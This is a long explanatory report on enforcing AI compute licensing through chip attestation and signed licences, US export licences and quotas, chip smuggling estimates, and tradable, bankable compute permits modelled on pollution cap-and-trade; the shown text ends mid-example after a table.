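# Enforcing compute licensing through hardware attestation and licence accounting

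## What a compute licence is and why its use has to be counted

Compute licensing is a proposed way of regulating artificial intelligence through the chips it runs on. The specialised chips that train and run large AI systems would work only with a licence from a regulator, and each licence would cover a limited amount of computing. A chip that used up its allowance would stop or slow down until its owner obtained more. Two American research institutes published versions of the idea in January 2024. No government has yet applied it to AI chips.

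Compute licensing is attractive because a regulator could halt dangerous work simply by no longer issuing licences. But an owner who has saved a year's worth of licences can keep computing for a year after the regulator stops. The regulator knows how much computing it has licensed, but to know when a halt would take effect, it also has to find out how much of that the chips have used, on which machines, and how much remains.

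### AI chips and the units of their work

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of a neural network's computation. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens and AI researchers adopted around 2010. A company training a large model links thousands of AI chips in a data centre. People in the field call the resulting computing power "compute".

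Engineers measure a chip's work in units such as operations, chip-hours and clock cycles. An operation is one basic arithmetic step, usually on numbers with a fractional part (a "floating-point operation"). Rules on AI training have tended to use this unit. For example, a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A clock cycle is one tick of the electronic pulse that synchronises a chip's circuits, and a modern AI chip completes one to two billion a second.

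The number of chip-hours or clock cycles needed for a given number of operations depends on how efficiently the chips are used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is roughly the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 116 days, or 28 million chip-hours. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they managed 40 per cent of their peak, the same run would take some 290 days and nearly 70 million chip-hours. It would use two and a half times as many chip-hours and clock cycles for the same number of operations.

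A limit in clock cycles therefore restricts how long a chip runs, but only loosely restricts how much arithmetic it does. Petrie (2024) accepted this in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the most detailed design for a chip licence so far, because the aim was to switch chips on or off, and clock cycles track running time closely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists energy, traffic to memory and traffic between chips among the other things a chip could meter, but leaves open which to choose and how to measure it securely.

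### Why regulators look to chips

The other ingredients of an AI system are hard to control because data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), a group from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, make the fullest case for working through hardware instead. They argue that large-scale computing is detectable, because it needs big buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical object, and quantifiable. They also argue that a few firms dominate its supply chain. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in chipmaking equipment. They also cite an estimate that, as of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced were high-end data-centre AI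 chips. Rules aimed at these chips could leave nearly all other computing alone.

Governments already act on this reasoning. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but a user in one country can rent chips in another, so a chip's location does not show who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a temporary rule to address this gap by limiting foreign countries' access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries, as CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

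The case has limits, and Sastry and colleagues set out many of them. Better algorithms let developers do more with less computing, some dangerous systems are small and specialised and need little of it, and controls put power over a valuable resource into few hands. Quantifiability is also less settled than Sastry and colleagues suggest when they write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". An owner can measure it, but verification is hard for a regulator in another country, who must rely on what the owner or the owner's chips report. Much of the design of chip licensing is meant to make that verification possible.

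### Three things called a licence

"Licence" can mean three arrangements in this field, and a single data centre can be subject to all of them. Suppose a cloud company outside the United States wants to fill a data centre with 10,000 American-designed AI chips.

Before the chips can ship, the seller may need an export licence, which is a government's legal permission to send stated goods to a stated recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences. The licence governs the sale but has no effect on how the chips work. If the cloud company later sends 2,000 of them across a border to a forbidden buyer, they will run exactly as before. O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence that AI chips are already being diverted on a large scale to countries under export controls.

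Once the building is running, a government or a treaty body might limit how much computing the company may do in a year. It could do so with a compute permit, an entitlement to a quantity of computing that is held in the company's account. Ten thousand chips running without a break would deliver 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so a permit for 60 million would let the company use a little over two thirds of its capacity. The company decides which chips to run and when, and under some schemes it could sell any part of the permit it does not need. Nothing in the chips enforces the limit, so a company that exceeds it faces a fine or a court case only if someone detects the excess.

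A chip licence is a digitally signed file that lets one particular chip do a stated amount of work. The example licence in Petrie's design allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At two billion cycles a second, that lasts a little under six days, after which the chip halts until it receives another file. To run continuously, each chip would need about 63 files a year, and the building's 10,000 chips would need about 630,000. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection. The owner can fetch the files on an ordinary computer and carry them to the chip.

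Chip licences, compute permits and export licences can work together. The issuer, who signs the chip licences, could grant them only up to the total in a company's compute permit, or only for chips that are still at the location approved in the export licence. But each has its own records, and one count can't reliably be inferred from another. For example, the export record shows that 10,000 chips were delivered, but not whether they have run for a day or a year.

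### The security tools behind a chip licence

A chip licence is only a file, which anyone can copy or edit. A few standard computer security tools, all already used for other purposes, are meant to make the licence binding.

A licensing scheme first has to stop people forging licences, which it can do with digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that the issuer calculates from a file's contents and a secret called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed even one digit of it since.

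Checking signatures achieves nothing if the owner can replace the software that does the checking. That software is part of the chip's firmware, the built-in code that controls the hardware. With secure boot, the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware each time it powers up, and does not start if the signature is wrong. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product documentation for a version of the H100 that has this feature.

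Device identity is a number or key that is unique to each chip and very difficult to change. It lets an issuer write a licence that only one chip will accept. A private key locked inside the chip does more than a serial number can, because the chip can sign messages with it to prove that it sent them.

An owner might still load the same licence into the same chip repeatedly. A monotonic counter, a stored number that can increase but never decrease, can prevent this. The chip stores the number of the last licence it accepted and rejects any licence whose number is not higher. Designers can build the counter from microscopic fuses that a current blows permanently, and manufacturers already use such counters to keep owners from reinstalling old firmware with known faults.

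All of this lets a chip check what it receives, while attestation lets it report its own state to a distant party. The chip collects facts about itself, such as its firmware version, and signs them with its private key. Anyone with the public key can then check where the report came from. In principle the report could also include how many licences the chip has redeemed, that is, loaded and marked as spent.

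An owner could keep a favourable signed report and send it again a month later, because its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the distant party sends a new nonce (a number used only once) with each request, and the chip has to include it in the signed reply. An old reply would contain the wrong number, so the distant party can reject it.

A valid signature with the right nonce shows that a particular chip produced a report after it was requested. The report's accuracy depends on the circuits and firmware that gathered its contents, which are in a building the chip's owner controls.

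### Where the proposal came from

The proposal grew out of export controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked the public for technical ideas that might support its restrictions on AI chips. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report proposed "operating licenses" for data-centre chips. A security module on each chip would block it from working without a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. The report compared this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. CNAS suggested that early versions could arrive as firmware updates tied to the terms of an export licence.

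CNAS argued that much of the necessary technology already existed. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. But commercial versions do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, whereas a chip licensing mechanism may have to withstand attacks by the chip's own owner. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to provide adequate protection. A later primer, CNAS (2024), used the now common term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for the wider family of such devices, covering anything built into data-centre AI hardware to serve a security or governance purpose.

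In the same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, another American research institute, published a working paper called *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions "to exempt items" from two categories of export control, because chips that a government could restrict after the sale might not need such strict limits on the sale itself. The paper divided a licensing mechanism into the licence, a meter that records how much the chip has done, and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out.

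Petrie's design followed in April 2024. CNAS and RAND had surveyed the field broadly, whereas Petrie wanted the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver soon, perhaps within a year and through firmware alone. Petrie also briefly proposed that owners might save up licences and that regulators could ask for attested proof of use before granting more. Much of what follows derives from this proposal. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop, still described research on AI chip licences as "nascent". The closest working example they found was Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their Intel chips.

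As of early December 2026, no government runs a licensing scheme of this kind on AI chips. The nearest measure in the United States is the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling. The version put before the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would make the Commerce Department require some means of verifying whether exported AI chips had been illegally diverted. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch", and it does not cover chips inside the United States. It accepts "attestations" as one means of compliance, but these are companies' statements that their chips are all accounted for and involve no signature from the chip. In November, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) listed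 the bill among three that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker to hold out had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to that package, which Congress had yet to pass. A law of this kind would help the government learn where chips are but would not make them stop running.

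In a scheme that did make them stop, the issuer would need more than its own records to know how its licences were used. For the 10,000-chip data centre in the example, those records would list some 630,000 files a year, each with a chip's identity, an amount of work and a signing date. The issuer could not tell from them whether a chip had redeemed its file and used up the permitted work, or whether the file was being kept on a disk for use after the issuer stopped signing.

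## How export licences and chip quotas are counted today

The United States already keeps accounts of AI chips through its export licences. Each licence covers a set amount and has an end date, and rules govern any amount the exporter doesn't use. In January 2025 the government also drew up quotas for the computing capacity that countries and companies could import. All of these accounts are in chips, dollars or processing speed rather than chip-hours or operations, so they can show how much computing a buyer could do but not how much the buyer has done.

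### Drawing down an export licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. The part of the regulations that governs licences, BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, limits a licence for physical goods by both quantity and dollar value. If BIS licensed a seller to ship the 10,000 chips for the foreign data centre in the earlier example, at $30,000 each, the licence would cover 10,000 chips and $300 million.

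The seller can send the chips together or in batches, and each batch reduces what remains on the licence. For each shipment, the seller files an electronic record that includes the licence number. The regulations normally allow the total value to exceed the licensed value by up to 10 per cent, so the seller could charge up to $330 million for the 10,000 chips without a new licence. They allow no excess in quantity, so after shipping 10,000 chips the seller cannot ship any more under that licence, even if the price has fallen and the total value is still below the dollar limit.

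A licence normally lasts four years. If the seller has shipped only 6,000 of 10,000 licensed chips by the end date, the right to ship the other 4,000 lapses. The seller can ask for an extension, but only while the licence is still valid, and BIS decides case by case. It generally agrees where, for example, the sale is part of a multi-year project or the goods take too long to manufacture. The regulations have no procedure for adding the unused 4,000 to a later licence. The separate US rules on arms exports explicitly require an exporter to apply for a new licence to ship the remaining balance of an expired one (eCFR, *Duration, renewal, and disposition of licenses*).

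The exporter must keep every licence, "whether used or unused, valid or expired", together with the shipping records, for five years. An inspector can use these papers to work out how much of a licence the exporter used and when.

BIS can change, suspend or revoke a licence at any time without notice. If a shipment is on its way, BIS can order its return or have it unloaded at a port. Revocation cancels the unshipped balance immediately, but chips that have arrived keep working.

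An exporter can transfer an unused licence only with written approval from BIS, which approves only one transfer of the same licence. The new holder must be subject to US jurisdiction, have a direct interest in the transaction and take on all the duties that come with the licence. Both sides must tell BIS whether the transfer involves any payment. The licence still covers only the goods, uses and parties named in the application, so the new holder could not use it to supply a different customer. These rules suit a company that has bought another's business, but they leave little room for a market in licences.

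### The quotas in the AI Diffusion rule

An ordinary export licence limits what one seller may ship, but not how many chips a country can obtain from all sellers combined. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, would have added a country-wide limit. It is the most detailed attempt so far to ration computing capacity among countries.

The rule used a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which US export controls already used to decide which chips needed a licence. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because they are half as long and the chip can perform twice as many operations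 a second on them. Exporters could add up the TPP of different chip models to get one total for a shipment.

The rule set no country quotas for 18 close partners of the United States, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. BIS kept its existing policy of normally refusing licences for China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS could raise this by up to 100 per cent for a country whose government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

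Suppose four companies in one of these countries each obtained a licence for 10,000 H100s. Each order would come to 158.24 million TPP, and the four together to 632.96 million. That would leave 157.04 million of the country's allocation, enough for 9,924 of the chips if a fifth company also wanted 10,000. BIS would have presumed in favour of applications up to the allocation and refused them beyond it. Later applicants would have had to wait for BIS to raise the limit or for some of the earlier chips to drop out of the count.

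Data centre companies could get larger quotas if they passed a BIS review of their ownership, customers and security. A company approved as a "national validated end user" received a separate quota for each country where BIS had approved it, and its chips did not count towards the country's 790 million. The quota grew in steps over the three years. Buyers of small quantities had their own annual limit and needed no licence.

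| Limit in the AI Diffusion rule | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | Available until the end of 2027 |
| One validated company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | Available in later quarters |
| The same company, first quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 | Available in later quarters |
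| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | BIS set no limits beyond 2027 |
| One buyer's small orders, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Lost at the end of the year |

Unused quota carried over under the country and company limits, but not under the limit on small orders. The country and company quotas capped the total installed, so a country that imported nothing in 2025 would still have had its full 790 million TPP in 2026. A validated company that installed nothing in 2025 could have installed 120,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2026. The limit on small orders applied to deliveries in a calendar year, so a buyer who took 700 H100s in 2025 could still take only 1,700 in 2026.

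BIS was not entirely consistent about how it would count the country quota. Its introduction to the rule described adding up the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year", which could suggest that the count restarted each January. But under the regulation itself, BIS was to count "cumulatively beginning in 2025", and elsewhere the introduction called the 790 million TPP a cumulative maximum for the whole period. An annual restart would have let a country import up to three times as much.

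Companies based in the partner countries could apply for a different status, "universal validated end user", which set limits as shares of their own computing capacity. They could place no more than 25 per cent of it outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their capacity in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed at most 70,000 in India, for example, but could have raised that limit by building more data centres at home.

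A quota shared by a whole country also gives companies a reason to apply early for more than they need, because every licence leaves less for their competitors. Two provisions of the rule would have limited this. Applicants had to submit a purchase order or similar contract, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Licences would also generally last one year instead of four. However, BIS would count chips against the quota when it licensed them, not when they shipped. The rule removed chips from the count if they were lost, damaged, broken, moved or resold, but it did not cover licences that expired before the exporter had used them.

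The exception for small orders relied largely on buyers' own statements. A buyer had to certify to each seller that its deliveries from all sellers that year had not reached 26.9 million TPP. The seller sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping, and had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the annual limit. These orders needed no licence, so they were not included in the country's count of licensed chips. A hundred separate buyers could together have imported 170,000 H100s a year this way, more than three times the country's three-year quota. BIS reduced the scope for abuse by applying the limit to the ultimate parent company, so that a business could not get around it by ordering through subsidiaries, and by excluding sales through distributors.

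Validated companies had much heavier reporting duties. Twice a year they had to tell BIS how many chips they had bought, transferred, installed, lost, scrapped or sold at each facility. They had to keep records for five years and open them to inspection, and those with national status also had to list their customers. These reports would have tracked chips after they were imported, but only for validated companies, whose chips were outside the country quota. For chips inside the quota, the rule said that losses and resales would reduce the count, but it did not require ordinary licence holders to report them.

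BIS never tested this system in practice. Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule remained on the books until BIS formally removed it in November 2026, although people often describe the 2025 announcement as its rescission, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exception for companies that make or store chips survived. In the 2025 text, exporters using this exception had to track the number of chips entering and leaving each facility and update their records at least every six months.

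### The rules that followed

The United States has made separate rules for sales to China and for data centres elsewhere that serve Chinese companies, but it has not replaced the country quotas with another worldwide set.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. BIS changed its licensing policy the following month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would now consider case by case applications to ship chips from the United States to users in China or Macau, if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is a successor to the H100 with more memory but about the same TPP, which is well below the 21,000 limit.

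Under the rule, an applicant must show that the total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau will be no more than half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The comparison runs from the model's first commercial shipments in the United States to the date of the application, so the limit rises with every further American sale. If American customers had received 100,000 H200s, for example, exporters could send 50,000 to China, which is about as much computing capacity as the AI Diffusion rule would have allowed most countries in three years.

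BIS can't calculate this ratio from its export records alone, because a sale inside the United States needs no export licence. The applicant has to supply the American shipment figures. A server manufacturer applying for a licence would presumably have to get them from Nvidia. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications, but left itself free to choose how.

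Applicants must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or use manufacturing capacity needed for them. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips match their stated specifications, though it can test a sample instead of every chip. The applicant must describe the Chinese customer's physical security and how it screens its own users. If the customer plans to rent out the chips remotely, the applicant must list any intended users from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS collects this information before the chips leave the United States, and the rule does not require regular reports on what happens to them afterwards.

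Two later measures concerned Chinese companies operating abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a licence requirement dating from November 2023 still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) attributes confusion about this requirement to the earlier decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule. The new rule on foreign data centres came into force on 19 November 2026. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS saw a risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. There is an exception for qualifying American companies.

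The November rule comes closer than the others to counting use. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. The limit applies to the combined total for all such customers, and an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the customers across several linked data centres. It also applies if an operator starts serving these customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an analysis by the chip research firm of that name.

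Even here the unit, TPP, measures processing speed, so a customer who rents 700 H100s for an afternoon counts the same as one who rents them all year, although the second could do more than a thousand times as much computing. The rule also depends on what sellers and operators know about their customers. Chips that a Chinese company rented through an intermediary could be left out of the total unless someone discovered who was behind the contract.

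### After delivery

An export record sets an upper limit on computing as long as the chips stay where the exporter sent them. For the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, that limit is 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If their owner secretly sells 2,000 of them across a border, the records will overstate the computing available in the first country by up to 17.5 million chip-hours a year and understate it in the second by the same amount. The exporter's paperwork will still be correct, because all 10,000 chips arrived.

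Regulators can look for missing chips by inspecting data centres, but this takes staff and the host country's cooperation. The AI Diffusion rule would have required applicants for national validated status to show they could verify that their chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals sent to nearby secure servers. The Chip Security Act, the anti-smuggling bill before Congress, also aims to detect diversion after export. Without such checks, BIS has to rely on inspections, tips and investigations to learn that a chip has moved.

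Estimates of smuggling are therefore very uncertain. In a June 2025 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other public evidence because nobody had a direct count. If the median is right and the chips were as fast as H100s, they could supply about 1.2 billion chip-hours a year, enough for about 17 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier. At the low end, the chips could complete only one such run a year.

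A more recent figure is much higher. SemiAnalysis says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December 2026. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts of power, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to between 750,000 and a million chips. This total is not directly comparable with the CNAS estimate, which covers a single year. AIAIAI.FYI also gives no range for the figure and doesn't explain how SemiAnalysis reached it. The figure therefore supports the possibility that the number of diverted chips is now far above the 2024 median more strongly than it supports any exact total.

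Either number would be large compared with the official quotas. The CNAS median estimate is nearly three times the 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion rule would have allowed most countries over three years. If smugglers bought those chips from foreign companies that had imported them legally, US records would still show them as delivered to the original buyers.

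## Compute permits that can be sold or saved

A compute permit would limit how much computation a company could do, whereas the American chip quotas limited how much hardware a country or company could acquire. Several proposals from 2026 would let companies trade such permits. The idea comes from cap-and-trade, which governments use to reduce air pollution. A regulator limits total emissions, divides that total into permits (often called allowances) and lets companies that need fewer sell to companies that need more. Many pollution schemes also let companies save unused permits for later years, which economists call banking.

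Permit banking matters even more than permit trading to a regulator who may one day want to halt AI work, because it gives companies a legal right to accumulate unused permits.

### Three proposals from 2026

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. Their scheme covers only inference, the running of finished models for users, because they fear that a cap on training would damage research. Companies that perform more than a set number of operations would receive free allowances each year, in units of electrical power. They could sell or save any surplus, and would face heavy penalties for using more than they held.

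The regulator would calculate each company's allowances as A = O × B × C. O is the number of operations the company performs, and B is a benchmark for the energy each operation should need. C is an adjustment, normally 1, which the regulator could raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish past violations. A company that needs energy E for each operation could then perform A ÷ E operations.

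Suppose a company performs 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year and the benchmark is one joule per trillion operations. With C at 1, its allowances come to 10<sup>15</sup> joules, or about 32 megawatts running all year. If its chips need only 0.8 joules per trillion operations, it can do the same work and have a fifth of its allowances left to sell or save. If they need 1.25 joules, its allowances cover only 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it must buy more allowances or do less computing.

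Despite the name, this formula sets no fixed ceiling. If every company doubled its operations, the next allocation would double too, unless the regulator tightened the benchmark. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies become more efficient, and total computing to fall as a result. But if B and E fall together, the permitted number of operations stays the same.

They also offer a proof that companies would compute less under their scheme. They assume that a company that performs *x* operations gets a model with an error of *x*<sup>−*k*</sup>, for some positive constant *k*, and pays a running cost of *a* per operation. The best number of operations is then (*k*/*a*)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>. If each operation also uses up a permit that the company could have sold for *b*, the real cost per operation is *a* + *b*, and the best number falls to (*k*/(*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>.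 If *k* is 1 and the permit price equals the running cost, the company computes 29 per cent less.

The number of allowances the company holds does not affect that result. A tax of b per operation would reduce computing just as much, and doubling everyone's allowances would change nothing in the model, because it assumes a fixed price. In a real market, the extra allowances would lower the price, perhaps to zero, and so shrink or eliminate the reduction in computing. The model also covers only one year and leaves out saving allowances.

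Another problem is that the proof assumes a company's decisions don't affect its allowances, but the formula ties them to its output. If a company is exactly at the benchmark, an extra operation uses some of its allowance this year but increases a later allocation by about the same amount. If prices are steady, the permit costs the company little more than the interest. The scheme would still reward companies for using less energy per operation, but would give them much less reason to perform fewer operations.

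In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article from February 2026, Christoph proposes a cap on the total computing available for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would decide which runs were high-stakes and set the cap for each period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the result would help set a multiplier on the permits that developer would need.

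Christoph gives no values for the multiplier. If it were 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one, the careful developer could do nearly twice as much computing with the same permits. The cap would therefore limit risk-weighted computing, and the total amount of computing actually done would depend on who bought the permits. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also borrows risk weights from bank regulation, but uses them to trigger stronger safeguards as a developer's capabilities grow faster. Christoph's article does not mention saving permits.

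The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen and five colleagues, recommends an international deal to delay AI systems smarter than humans until 2040. Under its permit scheme, countries would cap the robots and computing hardware they produced and sell permits to build them to the highest bidder. Companies could trade the permits, and the state would pay the auction revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), who quote the scheme in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, regard it as close to a tax on capital, but harder to evade because companies must pay before they build.

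According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, production in the scenario could grow no more than fourfold a year, and in 2032 the United States would have a cap of 80 million robots and computing hardware equal to 5 billion H100s. The reviewer doubts that the United States and China could easily agree on how to divide the robot cap, since dividing it by population or by existing stock would not suit both. The plan might also extend cap-and-trade beyond data centres to consumer chips if their production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

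Building a chip uses up its production permit, but the chip may then work for years. Five billion H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform about 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations a year, enough for some 600,000 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. The scenario relies on other measures, such as making all AI research public, to control what the hardware does. Saving permits would matter less here than under a constant cap. If companies kept every permit from one year and the cap then quadrupled, they could build five times the first year's amount in the second year instead of four times.

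| Proposal | What it caps | Who holds permits | Sale | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for inference, per year | Large AI companies, free of charge | Allowed | Allowed |
| Christoph | Risk-weighted computing for high-stakes training, per period | Developers, through auctions | Allowed | No rule given |
| AI Futures Project | Production of robots and computing hardware | Companies that build them, through auctions | Allowed | No rule in the quoted permit scheme |

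Members of the AI Futures Project have since proposed domestic rules based on shares of a company's computing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies might have to devote at least 70 per cent to serving customers and 25 per cent to safety work whose code and results they publish. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share used to make AI more capable, with auditors checking each company's logs. Under such rules, a company has no unused balance to carry forward unless the regulator creates one. A company that doubles its chips can also double its capabilities research and stay within the same percentage.

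### Arguments over saving

Developers don't use computing evenly over time. Only a few companies can attempt the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on institutions for governing AI. If permits lapsed every December, a company whose data centre opened late would lose the ones it had set aside, and a company with a surplus might use it on work of little value. The price of permits would also be unstable near the deadline, falling towards zero if companies together held too many and rising towards the fine if they held too few.

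Companies that can save permits for later years can spread their costs over time, and the saved permits can meet a sudden rise in demand that would otherwise drive up the price. Saving also rewards companies for computing less now, because they can use or sell the leftover permits later.

The drawback of letting companies save permits is that a yearly limit becomes a limit on the running total. If a regulator issues permits for 100 units a year and companies save 30 in each of three years, they can use 190 in the fourth. A rich company might also buy permits and hold them to keep its rivals from training, which would be easier in a market with few serious buyers. Regulators can restrict how many permits one company holds, as California does in its carbon market, or reduce the value of saved permits each year. Either rule would also weaken the benefits of saving.

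### What happened when polluters could save

The US sulphur dioxide programme, which began in 1995 to reduce acid rain, let participants save any number of allowances, each covering one ton of emissions. The first phase targeted 110 mostly coal-burning power plants. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), participants had 8.7 million allowances in 1995, emitted 5.3 million tons and saved the other 3.4 million allowances. By the end of 1999 they had saved about 11.6 million.

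A stricter phase, covering many more plants, began in 2000. The plants emitted 11.2 million tons that year against about 10 million new allowances, and used allowances they had saved to cover the difference. This supports both sides of the argument, because companies did cut early but could later exceed a year's allocation by about 12 per cent without breaking any rule.

Companies' saved allowances did not prevent a price spike. An allowance cost less than $200 in 2003 and about $1,600 in December 2005, when companies still had several million saved. One cause was a new EPA rule that would have made allowances issued for 2010 onwards worth only half as much in many eastern states, which raised the value of older ones. A court ruled against the EPA in 2008. The replacement rule did not accept the old allowances, and by 2012 they sold for less than a dollar. A regulator could also devalue saved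 compute permits. Companies that expected this would have a reason to use their permits quickly, perhaps when the regulator wanted less computing.

Christoph recounts that regulators of the European Union's carbon market issued too many permits after its 2005 launch and the price crashed. Companies could not carry permits from the first phase into 2008, and those permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007. From 2008 companies could save permits, but a recession cut emissions and foreign carbon credits added to the supply. By 2013 the surplus exceeded two billion permits, more than a year of the market's emissions. The price fell from close to €30 in 2008 to below €5.

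In 2019 the EU introduced the Market Stability Reserve to reduce the surplus. In its early years, if the surplus exceeded 833 million allowances, the reserve withheld an amount equal to 24 per cent of it from the next year's auctions. If the surplus fell below 400 million, it would release 100 million. In January 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion of the allowances in the reserve. Christoph estimates that emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent, although renewable energy policies also contributed.

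The reserve reduced the supply of new allowances so that companies would use the ones they had saved. It did not take any allowances from companies. A compute regulator could copy this to shrink a surplus gradually, but not to enforce a sudden halt. Companies could still use their saved permits after the regulator stopped issuing new ones, so it would need a legal power to freeze or cancel them.

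### Why the largest training run may matter more than the total

Carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount whichever company emits it, so a climate regulator can let companies trade permits freely under a cap on total emissions. The danger from AI training may depend more on the most capable system anyone builds than on the total computing power used. The paper on domestic regulation therefore favours extra scrutiny for any single training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and few rules for smaller ones.

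Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each receive a permit for 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year. In the first year, each uses 60 per cent of its permit and saves the rest. In the second year, A buys the operations B and C saved and uses all the operations it now holds on one training run.

| Operations, in units of 10<sup>26</sup> | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received in year 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
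| Used in year 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Saved | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Received in year 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Bought or sold | +1.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Used in year 2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

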